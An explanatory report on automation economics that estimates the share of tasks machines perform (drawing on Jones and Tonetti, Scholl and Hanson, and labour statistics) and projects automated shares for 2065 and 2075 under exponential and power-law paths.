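# How much work narrow AI will automate before general AI arrives: projections for the 2060s and 2070s

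## What does it mean to say that a share of work has been automated?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and it has gone on for centuries. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and elevator operators and typists once did work that software and simple robots now mostly handle. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest form of automation. Much of the debate about AI and jobs concerns general AI, meaning AI that could do nearly everything people do. Some forecasters think that is a long way off. The economist Robin Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, wrote that it "probably won't be here until 2150". Anyone who expects to wait even a few decades for general AI can ask the more modest question of how much work less capable machines will have taken over by the 2060s or 2070s.

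The 2060s and 2070s became the usual reference dates because of forecasts from 2016 to 2019. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found a similar date in responses gathered at three AI conferences, with even odds of AI that could do 99% of human tasks by about 2068. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, estimated that half of all work activities would be automated by around 2055, give or take twenty years. Most forecasts of general AI are now much earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers were asked when machines would do every task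 better and more cheaply than humans, their even-odds date was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. If the newer dates are right, general AI will arrive before the 2060s, so a projection of what narrow AI alone will have automated by then assumes that general AI arrives later than those forecasts.

### Tasks, jobs and two kinds of AI

A task is a single piece of work, such as sorting mail or checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The standard list of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, a Labor Department database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues illustrated the distinction by noting that AI might do half of a lawyer's typical tasks without replacing the lawyer.

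Economists study automation at the level of tasks because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the American shift away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations. Job titles and their shares of employment held steady, so counting job titles would have missed most of the change.

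Restrepo, an economist who has surveyed the research, describes automation as substituting capital for labour "in a widening range of tasks". A firm uses a machine for a task when a dollar spent on the machine produces at least as much as a dollar spent on wages. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write this condition as ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w, where ψₖ and ψₗ are the amounts of the task that one unit of capital and one unit of labour can produce, and r and w are the costs of those units.

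A machine doesn't have to be clever to meet that condition. This report therefore uses "narrow AI", sometimes called low-level AI, to mean any automation that does particular kinds of task but cannot do nearly everything people do, from a mail-sorting machine to a program that reads invoices. General AI can do nearly all the tasks people can, at least as well as they do.

Researchers draw the line between narrow and general AI in different places. Epoch AI, a research group, reserves the term artificial general intelligence for technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, including physical tasks and any that arise in the future. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, set the bar for human-level machine intelligence at more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks listed in O\*NET, judged against the median paid worker. That definition counts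 what machines can do collectively, so narrow systems that together passed 90% would meet it, and narrow AI by itself can never exceed that share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead asked separately about narrow systems working collectively and about a single broadly capable system, so under their definitions narrow AI could reach 99% of tasks without general AI existing.

### Which work, and how to weigh it

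The simplest way to measure a share of work is to count every task equally. Jones and Tonetti argue that this is correct for their model because its productivity terms already account for each task's importance. Most researchers weight tasks instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ten earlier schemes, including weighting tasks by workers' ratings of importance, weighting them by frequency, and giving supplemental tasks half the weight of core ones. Several of these schemes are poor guides to how much time tasks take. Barbers rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they surely spend much longer cutting hair.

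Weighting tasks by hours can change the result considerably. If core tasks count fully and supplemental tasks count half, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, including drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and making referrals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up 16% of the therapist's working time. Across the economy, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped out of the top 25 when tasks were weighted by time. The time estimates rest partly on a language model's judgement of which of two tasks takes longer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but few people would dispute that weighting by time lowers the figure for massage therapists.

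Measuring work by wages gives yet another share, because some tasks pay more per hour than others. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey study (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the non-physical work best suited to automation accounts for roughly 44% of American working hours and about 40% of wages.

Measures of automation also differ in their base, the set of tasks they count. The automated share, which Jones and Tonetti measure, is the fraction of all tasks in an economy that machines perform, including those they took over generations ago. The share of today's human work is the fraction of the tasks people still do at some starting date that machines have taken over by a later one. Surveys of experts usually use this narrower base. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, asked about "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do".

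Their respondents thought that AI could already do 21.5% of those tasks in 2018, though people were still being paid to do them. The question was about technical potential, which is the share of work that existing technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the actual use of machines in place of people, and it lags behind. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Yee and colleagues put technical potential at 57% of American working hours, counting technologies demonstrated so far only in a laboratory, and add that adoption may take decades. Electricity took more than thirty years to spread. Jones and Tonetti estimate adoption instead. They had a language model judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each task, and told it to account for the fraction of farms or firms that had made the change.

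A weaker notion, exposure, is often mistaken for either of these. Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the best-known study counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. Someone still does the task. Even by this loose standard, actual use falls short of what is possible. In computer and mathematical work, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks but in practice affect 33% of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*.

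### An economy of ten tasks

An invented economy with ten tasks shows how much these choices matter. Machines took over three of the tasks long ago. People spend 100 hours a week on the other seven and earn $2,000 for it. Machines then take over two more, sorting mail and checking invoices. The hours and wages below are from just before that change.

| Task | Who does it | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly pay |
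|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing grain | Machines, long ago | – | – | – |
| Spinning yarn | Machines, long ago | – | – | – |
| Fetching water | Machines, long ago | – | – | – |
| Sorting mail | Machines, from now on | 4 | $15 | $60 |
| Checking invoices | Machines, from now on | 8 | $35 | $280 |
| Cleaning | People | 22 | $12 | $264 |
| Cooking | People | 24 | $14 | $336 |
| Nursing | People | 22 | $24 | $528 |
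| Teaching | People | 12 | $31 | $372 |
| Mending roofs | People | 8 | $20 | $160 |

The automated share has risen from 30% to 50% if all ten tasks count equally. If the three tasks that were already automated are excluded, machines have taken over two of the remaining seven, or 29% of today's human work. That figure falls to 12% when tasks are weighted by hours and to 17% when they are weighted by wages. The wage figure is higher than the hours figure because checking invoices pays well.

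The full list of ten tasks can also be weighted by hours, but the hours must come from a period when people did all ten, since nobody now spends any time fetching water. Suppose that threshing, spinning and fetching water then took 60 of every 100 working hours, and mail and invoices took two. With those weights, the recent automation of mail and invoices raises the automated share only from 60% to 62%.

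The share also differs depending on whether it includes all the work that software could do (technical potential) or only the work it is used for (adoption). If the invoice program works at every firm but only half of them use it, technical potential is 12% of hours and adoption is 8%.

Forecasts also cover periods of different length, so comparing them requires a yearly figure. The automation rate is the percentage of the tasks still done by people that passes to machines in a year. Jones and Tonetti define it as β̇/(1−β), where β is the automated share and β̇ the speed at which it grows. If the two tasks in the example passed to machines over twenty years, the rate was about 1.7% a year. (Dividing the total fall of 29% by twenty gives 1.4%, which is too low because each year's percentage applies to a smaller remainder.) If tasks are counted equally, the rate is the same on either base,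 because a fall from 70% to 50% of all tasks is proportionally the same as a fall from seven tasks to five. The rate still depends on how tasks are weighted and on whether it counts tasks that machines have actually taken over or those they merely could.

### When new tasks appear

Suppose people in the same economy take on three new tasks: servicing the sorting machine, auditing the invoice program and teaching yoga. Machines now perform five of the thirteen tasks, so the automated share has dropped from 50% to 38%, although machines still do every task they did before. People now have eight tasks, one more than they had before the latest machines came.

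Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, borrows the terms "displacement" and "reinstatement" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines displace people from some tasks, and innovation reinstates them in others where people have the advantage.

Most researchers deal with the problem by keeping the list of tasks fixed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues limited it to the tasks of 2018. Jones and Tonetti include only tasks that people have always done in some form, which excludes "repair the computer". They treat an invention as a new procedure for an old task, so tilling the soil remains one task whether the farmer uses hand tools, an ox and plough, or a satellite-steered tractor. They also assume that a task never returns from machines to people, so with a fixed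 list the automated share can only rise.

A fixed list of tasks makes automation measurable, but it leaves out tasks that emerge later. A forecast that machines will be able to do 99% of 2018's tasks by 2068 could therefore be correct even if most adults still have jobs in 2068, doing work that nobody paid for in 2018. General AI, as Epoch AI defines it, could do the new tasks too.

### Half the tasks, but not half the jobs

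The share of jobs lost can also differ from the share of tasks automated, because it depends on how tasks are divided among workers. In the ten-task economy, automating mail sorting and invoice checking eliminates a clerk's job if one clerk does all of that work and nothing else. But if the cook, the nurse and the teacher each handle their own mail and invoices, all three get some hours back and no job has to disappear.

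Imas makes the same point by comparing a job of twenty tasks with a job of one. Automating one task leaves nineteen for a person to do in the first job, but eliminates the second job. Firms also have more reason to pay for automation that removes the last human task in a job, because they save the whole wage only when no human tasks remain. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure.

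If a job survives partial automation, the worker can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks. Imas describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each human task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If machines take over five of a job's ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five and does each of them twice as well. Total output then rises even if the machines do their five only slightly more than half as well as the worker did. This result depends on multiplying the qualities together, which suits cooking, where one botched step can ruin a dish, better than sales, where a late expense report does little harm.

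When each worker produces more, employment can rise or fall depending on how much more customers buy. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If buyers want no more calculators than before, nine of the workers lose their jobs. If the lower price attracts enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

Wages can rise or fall when computers take over part of a job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their wages rose by 39%, while employment of inventory clerks grew by 175% and their wages fell by 13%. Gans, summarising the paper's argument, attributes the difference to which tasks were automated. When software removes the simple part of a job, the remaining work demands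 more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. When it removes the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls.

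## How much work have machines taken over so far?

The most complete estimate covers private business in the United States. Jones and Tonetti put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These figures measure adoption and include tasks that machines took over long before 1950.

The share of tasks automated grew by 22 percentage points in the first 25 years and by nine in the last 23. As a percentage of the tasks people still did, the pace barely changed, because there were fewer tasks left to automate.

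| Year | Tasks done by machines | Tasks left to people | Automation rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | – |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 1.6% a year |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 1.9% a year |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 1.7% a year |

Over the whole period, the rate averaged 1.7% a year, which Jones and Tonetti describe as around 2%. By 2023, machines had taken over 72% of the tasks that people still did in 1950, or 48 of every 67.

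The 81% figure covers only private business, which excludes government, nonprofits and household staff, and with them most American schools and hospitals. Much of the work in those places is done face to face or by hand, so the share for the whole economy is probably lower.

In recent years machines did about half of the tasks in retail and more than 85% of those in making computers and electronics. The rate at which machines are taking over tasks also differs between industries, as the table shows. The last column gives how long machines would take, at each rate, to take over half of the tasks that humans still do.

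| Sector | Period | Automation rate | Years to halve the human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% a year | 41 |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% a year | 35 |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% a year | 43 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% a year | 29 |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 3.2% a year | 22 |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% a year | 17 |

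The rate in software rose substantially. The rate in retail is less certain because Jones and Tonetti give it as 1.6% in their results table but under 1% in their text. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

### How a language model scored seventy years of work

No statistical agency records which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that uses a language model to find sources and write a report from them, to review the historical literature on each sector. They had considered hiring research assistants to do this.

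They first asked the model to list tasks essential to a sector. (They describe a list of 150 tasks, but they ask for 100 in the instructions they print for motor vehicles.) Every task had to be one that people could do in principle, and that the industry already did in 1950 and still does. They also told the model not to neglect tasks that machines now do entirely, such as painting car bodies. Their examples included engine assembly, windshield installation and factory management.

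Next the model estimated how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals, from 1957 to 2017 for motor vehicles. Where automation was partial, it gave a fraction such as 10%, 35% or 85%. It was supposed to use only reputable empirical sources about the industry and to ignore economists' models of growth, which might have fed the theory back into the data.

Suppose a sector had three tasks, and the model scored them at 60%, 30% and 0% automated in 1957 and at 100%, 80% and 6% in 2017. The simple average gives an automated share of 30% in 1957 and 62% in 2017. The share left to people fell from 70% to 38% over those sixty years, which is an automation rate of 1.0% a year.

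Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and they have not yet reported a check of the scores by human historians. Their January 2026 lecture slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), mention using Google's Gemini as a second scorer. Agreement between two language models would be only mildly reassuring, since both learned from much the same books and articles. In the March paper, they promise to refine the instructions and do many repeated runs, which would show how much the answers vary between runs. The instructions for scoring car factories still refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated, which suggests haste.

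The series may also be steadier than the evidence justifies. A model that has to fill in figures for seven dates for one task may well produce a smooth rise even where the sources contain little about the decades in between. The overall rise from 1950 to 2023 is therefore more reliable than the differences between one quarter-century and the next.

The list excludes new tasks. If people do most of them, the automated share is higher than it would be on a list of today's tasks.

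The estimate also depends on how finely the model divides work into tasks. "Management of the factory" and "windshield installation" each count as one task, though the first could be split into many smaller ones. Jones and Tonetti have a reason for weighting tasks equally, but it doesn't determine where one task ends and the next begins. If machines did 33 of 100 listed tasks in 1950 and 81 in 2023, splitting each of the 19 tasks still done by people in two would bring the total to 119. The automated share in 2023 would drop from 81% to 68%, and the automation rate since 1950 would drop from 1.7% to 1.1% a year, although nobody's work had changed. Splitting the automated tasks more finely would raise both figures.

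### What the productivity figures allow

Jones and Tonetti test what would follow if the true automation rate were only half the language model's estimate, and their conclusions change greatly.

Official statistics show that productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, after allowing for the growth of capital and labour. Some of that growth came from machines improving at the tasks they do. The rest, which Jones and Tonetti call baseline growth, came from people getting better at their own tasks and from everything else, such as better products or a better allocation of resources. They show that baseline growth can be no higher than

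Â − x/(1 − σ)

where Â is the growth of output per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, x is the automation rate, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3, which means that every task is essential. With Â at 2.3% and x at 1.7%, the limit comes to −0.1%. On these numbers baseline growth was nil or slightly negative, and the gains came from moving work to machines that kept improving.

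Halving x raises the limit to 1.1%, so baseline growth could explain nearly all of the 1.2%. It also lowers the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In software, the minimum falls below zero.

Their most striking historical claim is just as sensitive. They estimate that if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. The March paper gives no matching figure for a halved rate. The January slides do, with σ at 0.5: the loss falls from 134% to 45%. (A loss above 100% means that productivity would have shrunk.)

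The formula can also be used to test the rate itself. If baseline growth was not negative, meaning that people did not get worse at their work and nothing else dragged productivity down, x was at most (1 − σ) times Â. That ceiling is about 1.6% a year when σ is 0.3, and it falls from about 2.1% to about 1.2% as σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the range Jones and Tonetti try. It depends on their assumption that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour as the average human task, and they concede that baseline growth may have been negative. Still, the language model's 1.7% is near the highest rate consistent with the productivity figures. The true rate could easily be half that and still fit them, but it could not be twice that.

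If automation had proceeded at half the rate, machines would have gone from doing 33% of tasks in 1950 to 64% by 2023, rather than 81%.

### Twenty years of ratings that hardly moved

A very different measurement suggests that little has changed. The O\*NET database rates how automated each job is, on a five-point scale from not at all to completely. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) collected 1,505 of these expert ratings, covering 832 American job types between 1999 and 2019, to look for signs of the automation revolution that many commentators were announcing.

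The average reported level of automation did not change significantly in twenty years, and neither did the kinds of job that scored highly. Scholl and Hanson found that 25 ordinary features of a job explain about 55% of the variation in how automated it is. The strongest predictor is whether equipment sets the pace of work. Two well-known forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable to automation did match the jobs that were already automated, but together with pay and employment they explained only about 15% of the variation, and they added little to the 25 features. Jobs whose automation rating rose did not, on average, lose pay or workers.

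Hanson later added to the post *No Recent Automation Revolution* (Hanson, 2020) that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much. This extends the flat trend to about 2024.

At Jones and Tonetti's rate, machines took over more than a quarter of the remaining human tasks between 1999 and 2019, yet the people who rated American jobs for O\*NET reported no more automation than before. Both can be right because Jones and Tonetti follow a fixed list of tasks, while an O\*NET rating describes a job as it is on the day of the rating. A task that a machine does entirely by itself tends to drop out of the job, and therefore out of later ratings.

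Workers' reports can understate how much of their work machines have taken over, because workers may stop counting tasks that machines do unattended. For example, if a machine does two of a clerk's ten tasks, the job is 20% automated. If machines take over four more tasks in the next twenty years, 60% of the original job is automated. But if five of those six tasks now run unattended on a server, the clerk may no longer think of them as part of the job. The clerk would then count only five tasks, one of them done by a machine, and still report that the job is 20% automated.

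The job description for proofreaders dropped laying the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board and added consulting reference books on grammar and composition, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), an account of a talk by the economist David Autor. Across all occupations between 1977 and 2018, 64.5% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, and 75.6% of those that appeared were abstract, meaning that they called for reasoning, creativity or dealing with people. If jobs keep losing their most mechanical tasks and gaining less mechanical ones, their ratings can stay level for a long time.

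People's standards may also have shifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 would seem quaint in 2019, so workers who compare their jobs with others of the same year would give middling scores in both years. Hanson accepts this possibility in *Automation* (Hanson, 2019), where he quotes the paper's conclusion that if standards drifted, "automation may have increased greatly during this period". The paper also contains a hint that they did, because job features changed in ways that should have raised the average rating by about a third of a standard deviation, but the average did not change.

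The ratings are also sparse. There are 1,505 reports on 832 job types, or fewer than two per job on average for the whole period. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) explain that each yearly release of O\*NET updates about a hundred occupations and carries over older ratings for roughly eight hundred more. A survey this sparse could miss the rise that Jones and Tonetti's series implies between 1999 and 2019, which is about eight percentage points, or a third of one step on a five-point scale.

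Sampson, a business professor, tested two published predictions of job automation against later O\*NET data and found that the more automated a job was at the start, the less its automation rating rose afterward. Automated tasks may have dropped out of those jobs, or the first ratings may have been too high by chance and the next ones closer to normal.

Scholl and Hanson's evidence is therefore a weak measure of how much work machines have taken over. It is better evidence on their own question of whether the pace or direction of automation had recently changed. Neither they nor Jones and Tonetti found that automation had accelerated in the two decades before 2019.

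### Farms, vanished occupations and jobs at risk

Employment records go back much further than either measure, and reading them doesn't require a language model. About three in four American workers farmed in 1800. By 1900 about 40% did, by 1950 about 12%, and today about 1.5%. The share has fallen by an average of 1.7% a year for more than two centuries.

The match with Jones and Tonetti's rate is partly a coincidence. Machines are the main reason so few people can now feed so many, but farming's share of workers also fell because families spend a smaller part of their income on food as they grow richer, and because some of the work moved to factories that make tractors and fertiliser. The share of workers in farming has fallen by nearly 3% a year since 1950, while the language model's scores imply that machines took over farm tasks at 2% a year. The comparison still shows that automation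 at around 2% a year, kept up for generations, can remove nearly all the human work from what was once the largest industry, slowly enough that most of the change happens between generations.

Automation rarely eliminates whole occupations. The economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. Others disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology made the occupation obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

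Steep declines in an occupation's employment are also uncommon. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. Only 21, which held 1% of all jobs in 1999, shrank by half or more per decade. Another 55 grew by half or more per decade.

The Bureau also checked 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of work at risk, including truck drivers, cashiers, interpreters, loan officers and lawyers. Together they had 31.2 million jobs in 2008 and 33.5 million in 2019, and their share of all American jobs stayed at about 21%. The Bureau's projection from a decade earlier was almost exactly right for the group as a whole.

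Between 2008 and 2018, employment fell in some occupations and grew in others. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of computer programmers by 41%. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49%, despite the arrival of free machine translation, and customer service jobs grew by 32%.

These counts are good evidence against the mass job losses that some writers expected by 2019, but much weaker evidence of the share of tasks that machines perform. As the Bureau points out, automation can lower prices and bring in customers, firms can give workers other duties, and a growing population needs more of most things. Employment can therefore hold up while machines take over tasks. Autor and Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but employment fell only among accounting clerks, so headcounts alone would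 not have shown the automation of inventory work.

Income is a little more informative, though it has a similar weakness. In the data Jones and Tonetti use, owners of capital received 35% of private business income in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. Capital includes buildings as well as machines, so this isn't a measure of automation. But if machines perform 81% of tasks and all capital together earns 42% of income, most of what machines do must have become cheap. This is clearest for computers, whose share of income has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3%, while the amount of computing has grown enormously. Machines could therefore perform 81% of tasks while most income still goes to workers.

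### Where the workers went

Employment has nearly tripled since 1950, from about 59 million people to about 161 million. That is consistent with machines having taken over 72% of the tasks that people did in 1950, partly because more people now work on each task that remains. The population has grown, and richer customers want more nursing, teaching and restaurant meals than their grandparents could afford.

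The other part is new work. Autor and several co-authors found that about 60% of Americans now work in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which adds titles, such as wind turbine technician, as people begin to report them.

A new job title does not always mean new tasks. A turbine technician climbs, inspects, tightens bolts and writes up the results, all tasks that people already did in 1940. Jones and Tonetti would call much of this a new procedure for old tasks, and on their fixed list it would count as work that machines have not yet taken over. The 60% figure is therefore best read as a measure of how much jobs have been rearranged, not of how many tasks are new. It does not conflict with the claim that machines have taken over most of the old tasks.

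New work has not always kept up with automation. Quartz reported in 2019 on economists who found that technology created roughly as many jobs as it destroyed between 1947 and 1987, but that between 1987 and 2017 automation displaced many workers without creating as much new work. *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future* (Graetz, 2020) also presents evidence that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks in recent decades. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the automation rate was much the same before and after 1987. If that is right, the change since then is due less to faster automation than to a shortage of new tasks for people.

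## What would the share be in 2065 and 2075 if the past pace continued?

Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation in American private business has averaged 1.7% a year since 1950. If that pace continued, machines would perform about 91% of all tasks in 2065 and 92% in 2075.

The calculation needs only the share of tasks that people did at the start, H₀, and the automation rate, x. Each year machines take over a fraction x of whatever people still do, so the human share shrinks in proportion to its own size. After t years it is

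H₀ × e^(−xt)

People did 19% of tasks in 2023. For 2065, 42 years later, xt is 0.017 × 42, or 0.714, and e^(−0.714) is 0.49. People would then do 49% of their 2023 share, or 9.3% of all tasks, and machines would do the other 90.7%.

The table gives results for that rate, for half of it, and for the rates in two industries that automated quickly.

| Automation rate after 2023 | Automated share in 2065 | Automated share in 2075 | Share of 2023's human tasks taken over by 2065 | Share of 2023's human tasks taken over by 2075 |
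|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical rate) | 87% | 88% | 30% | 36% |
| 1.7% (private business) | 91% | 92% | 51% | 59% |
| 3.2% (software and publishing) | 95% | 96% | 74% | 81% |
| 4.2% (computers and electronics) | 97% | 98% | 83% | 89% |

These figures are simple arithmetic on Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates, not their forecast. Their model has the automation rate rising over time.

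The results for 0.85% assume that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 and that the pace then halved. But if the true rate was always half the language model's estimate, machines did only 64% of tasks in 2023 and would reach 75% in 2065 and 77% in 2075. That lowers the 2065 figure by 12 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the results for the slowest and fastest rates in the table.

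### Why 91% of all tasks is half of today's human work

If all work consisted of 100 equally important tasks, machines would have done 81 of them in 2023 and people 19. If machines then took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, they would be doing nearly ten more by 2065. The automated share would rise from 81% to 91%, and machines would have taken over more than half of the 19 tasks that people did in 2023.

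The second measure equals 1 − e^(−xt), so it doesn't depend on the starting share. By 2065, at 1.7% a year, machines would take over 51% of the tasks humans did in 2023, whether machines started with 81% of all tasks or 64%. The second measure is therefore safer to use for the whole economy, where the starting share is probably lower than in private business.

At a constant rate, the automated share would never quite reach 100%. It would reach 99% in about 2196 at 1.7% a year, or in about 2093 at 4.2% a year.

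### Turning a forecast into a yearly rate

The same formula works in reverse. If a forecaster expects machines to take over a fraction s of the tasks people do now within t years, the implied automation rate is

x = −ln(1 − s) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the forecast is for the automated share, replace 1 − s with the human share at the end divided by the human share at the start.

Suppose someone in 2023 predicted "90% automation by 2050", 27 years later. If this meant 90% of the tasks people were still doing, a tenth of them would remain, and the implied rate is −ln(0.1)/27, or 8.5% a year, five times the historical pace. If it meant 90% of all tasks, the human share would only have to fall from 19% to 10%, and the implied rate is −ln(10/19)/27, or 2.4% a year.

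An implied rate is an average over the whole period, so the same rate can describe steady progress or decades of little change followed by a jump. A forecast of exactly 100% has no finite rate, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Many forecasts also estimate what could technically be automated, whereas the historical 1.7% measures adoption.

### If the easy tasks go first

If the rate is constant, a task people have done for centuries is as likely to be automated next year as any other task. The rate has been roughly constant since 1950, staying between 1.6% and 1.9% in each period. Using either of those figures instead of 1.7% would change the 2065 share by less than one percentage point.

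Still, firms have reason to automate the easy tasks first and leave harder ones for later. Suppose machines take over the easier half of the tasks people did in 2023 at 3% a year and the harder half at 0.4%. The average rate would start at 1.7% and fall to 0.9% by 2075 as fewer easy tasks remained. Machines would then have taken over 49% of 2023's human tasks by 2075, instead of 59% at a constant 1.7%.

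Machines may never take over some tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which people keep 5% of all tasks for good. They also list work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If people do keep 5% of tasks, the historical figures imply that machines took over the rest at 2.0% a year. At that pace, the automated share would be 89% in 2065 and 90% in 2075, so the 5% that people keep would make little difference by then.

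### A slower curve

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe an economy in which automation slows much more. In their model, machines learn each task from data that the economy produces by doing the task. More data make machines more productive, so tasks with plenty of useful data become cheap enough to automate early. But the returns to data diminish. Productivity in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is a number between zero and one. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by only 15%.

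In the long run, the human share in this model is roughly proportional to

(1 + t/τ)^(−η/(1 − η))

where τ is roughly the time it takes for new data to matter as much as the data that existed at the start. This is a power law, meaning that the share falls as a power of time. When η is 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, and each halving of the human share eventually takes sixteen times as long as the one before. On an exponential path at 1.7% a year, every halving takes 41 years. People keep a long tail of tasks under the power law even though machines are capable of doing them, because paying a person remains cheaper than paying for the computing.

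Farboodi and colleagues don't tie their model to calendar years. To compare the two curves, we can assume that both start in 2023 with a human share of 19% and an automation rate of 1.7%. Then τ is about 15 years if η is 0.2 and about 59 years if η is 0.5.

| Path from 2023 | Automated share in 2065 | Automated share in 2075 | Share of 2023's human tasks taken over by 2075 | Year that share reaches half |
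|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 91% | 92% | 59% | 2064 |
| Power law, η = 0.5 | 89% | 90% | 47% | 2082 |
| Power law, η = 0.2 | 86% | 87% | 31% | 2244 |

The automated shares in 2075 differ by only five percentage points across the paths, but nearly twice as large a share of the tasks humans still did in 2023 is automated by then on the exponential path as on the slowest one.

The slowest path fits poorly with the past. If a power law with η at 0.2 had applied since 1950, starting from a rate of 1.6%, the rate would have dropped below 0.3% by 2023, but Jones and Tonetti found only a slight slowdown after 2000. The model could still hold, since most machines of that period did not learn from data, but the slowdown would have to begin about now.

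Farboodi and colleagues also chose 0.2 as an illustration rather than estimating it from economic data. They based the general form on the finding that language models make fewer errors when trained on more data, and they acknowledge that linking those errors to economic productivity is a substantial assumption.

The result also requires a fixed stock of machines and computers. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more of them, machines take over every task in finite time. Letting data from one task help with others has a smaller effect. In their simulations with a fixed stock, it gave automation a one-time boost but did not change its long-run speed.

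### Are physical tasks the hard ones?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at checkers than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. If this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, holds, the tasks left to people will increasingly be physical ones that are hard to automate.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection had a very long time to refine sight and movement, and animals that were bad at either tended to die. Mathematics and programming are recent and had little effect on survival. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, about as many as one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing as a brain, and far more data, so Erdil concludes that the brain must have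 better algorithms for what it does well. He expects software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied this reasoning to about 19,000 tasks in the O\*NET database. A language model scored each task on how much performance varies between people, how much unwritten know-how it needs, how much data exists and how far the brain's algorithms surpass those of AI. Management and science jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Schaal built the index from the theory, so it shows which jobs would be safer if the theory is right, but it can't be used to test the theory. The scores had no positive correlation with indices that researchers made before large language models, which suggests that such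 rankings can go out of date quickly.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) estimates how long the gap between automating cognitive and physical work might last. Bara roughly estimates that a language model needs 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second to reason, while a robot needs 10^15 to 10^18 to see, plan and move in real time. In a worked example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 operations if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical. Bara assumes that machines must replace a billion hours of work a year and that the world's computing capacity starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. There would then be enough computing for the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and for the physical work after about 92 years, or around 2117.

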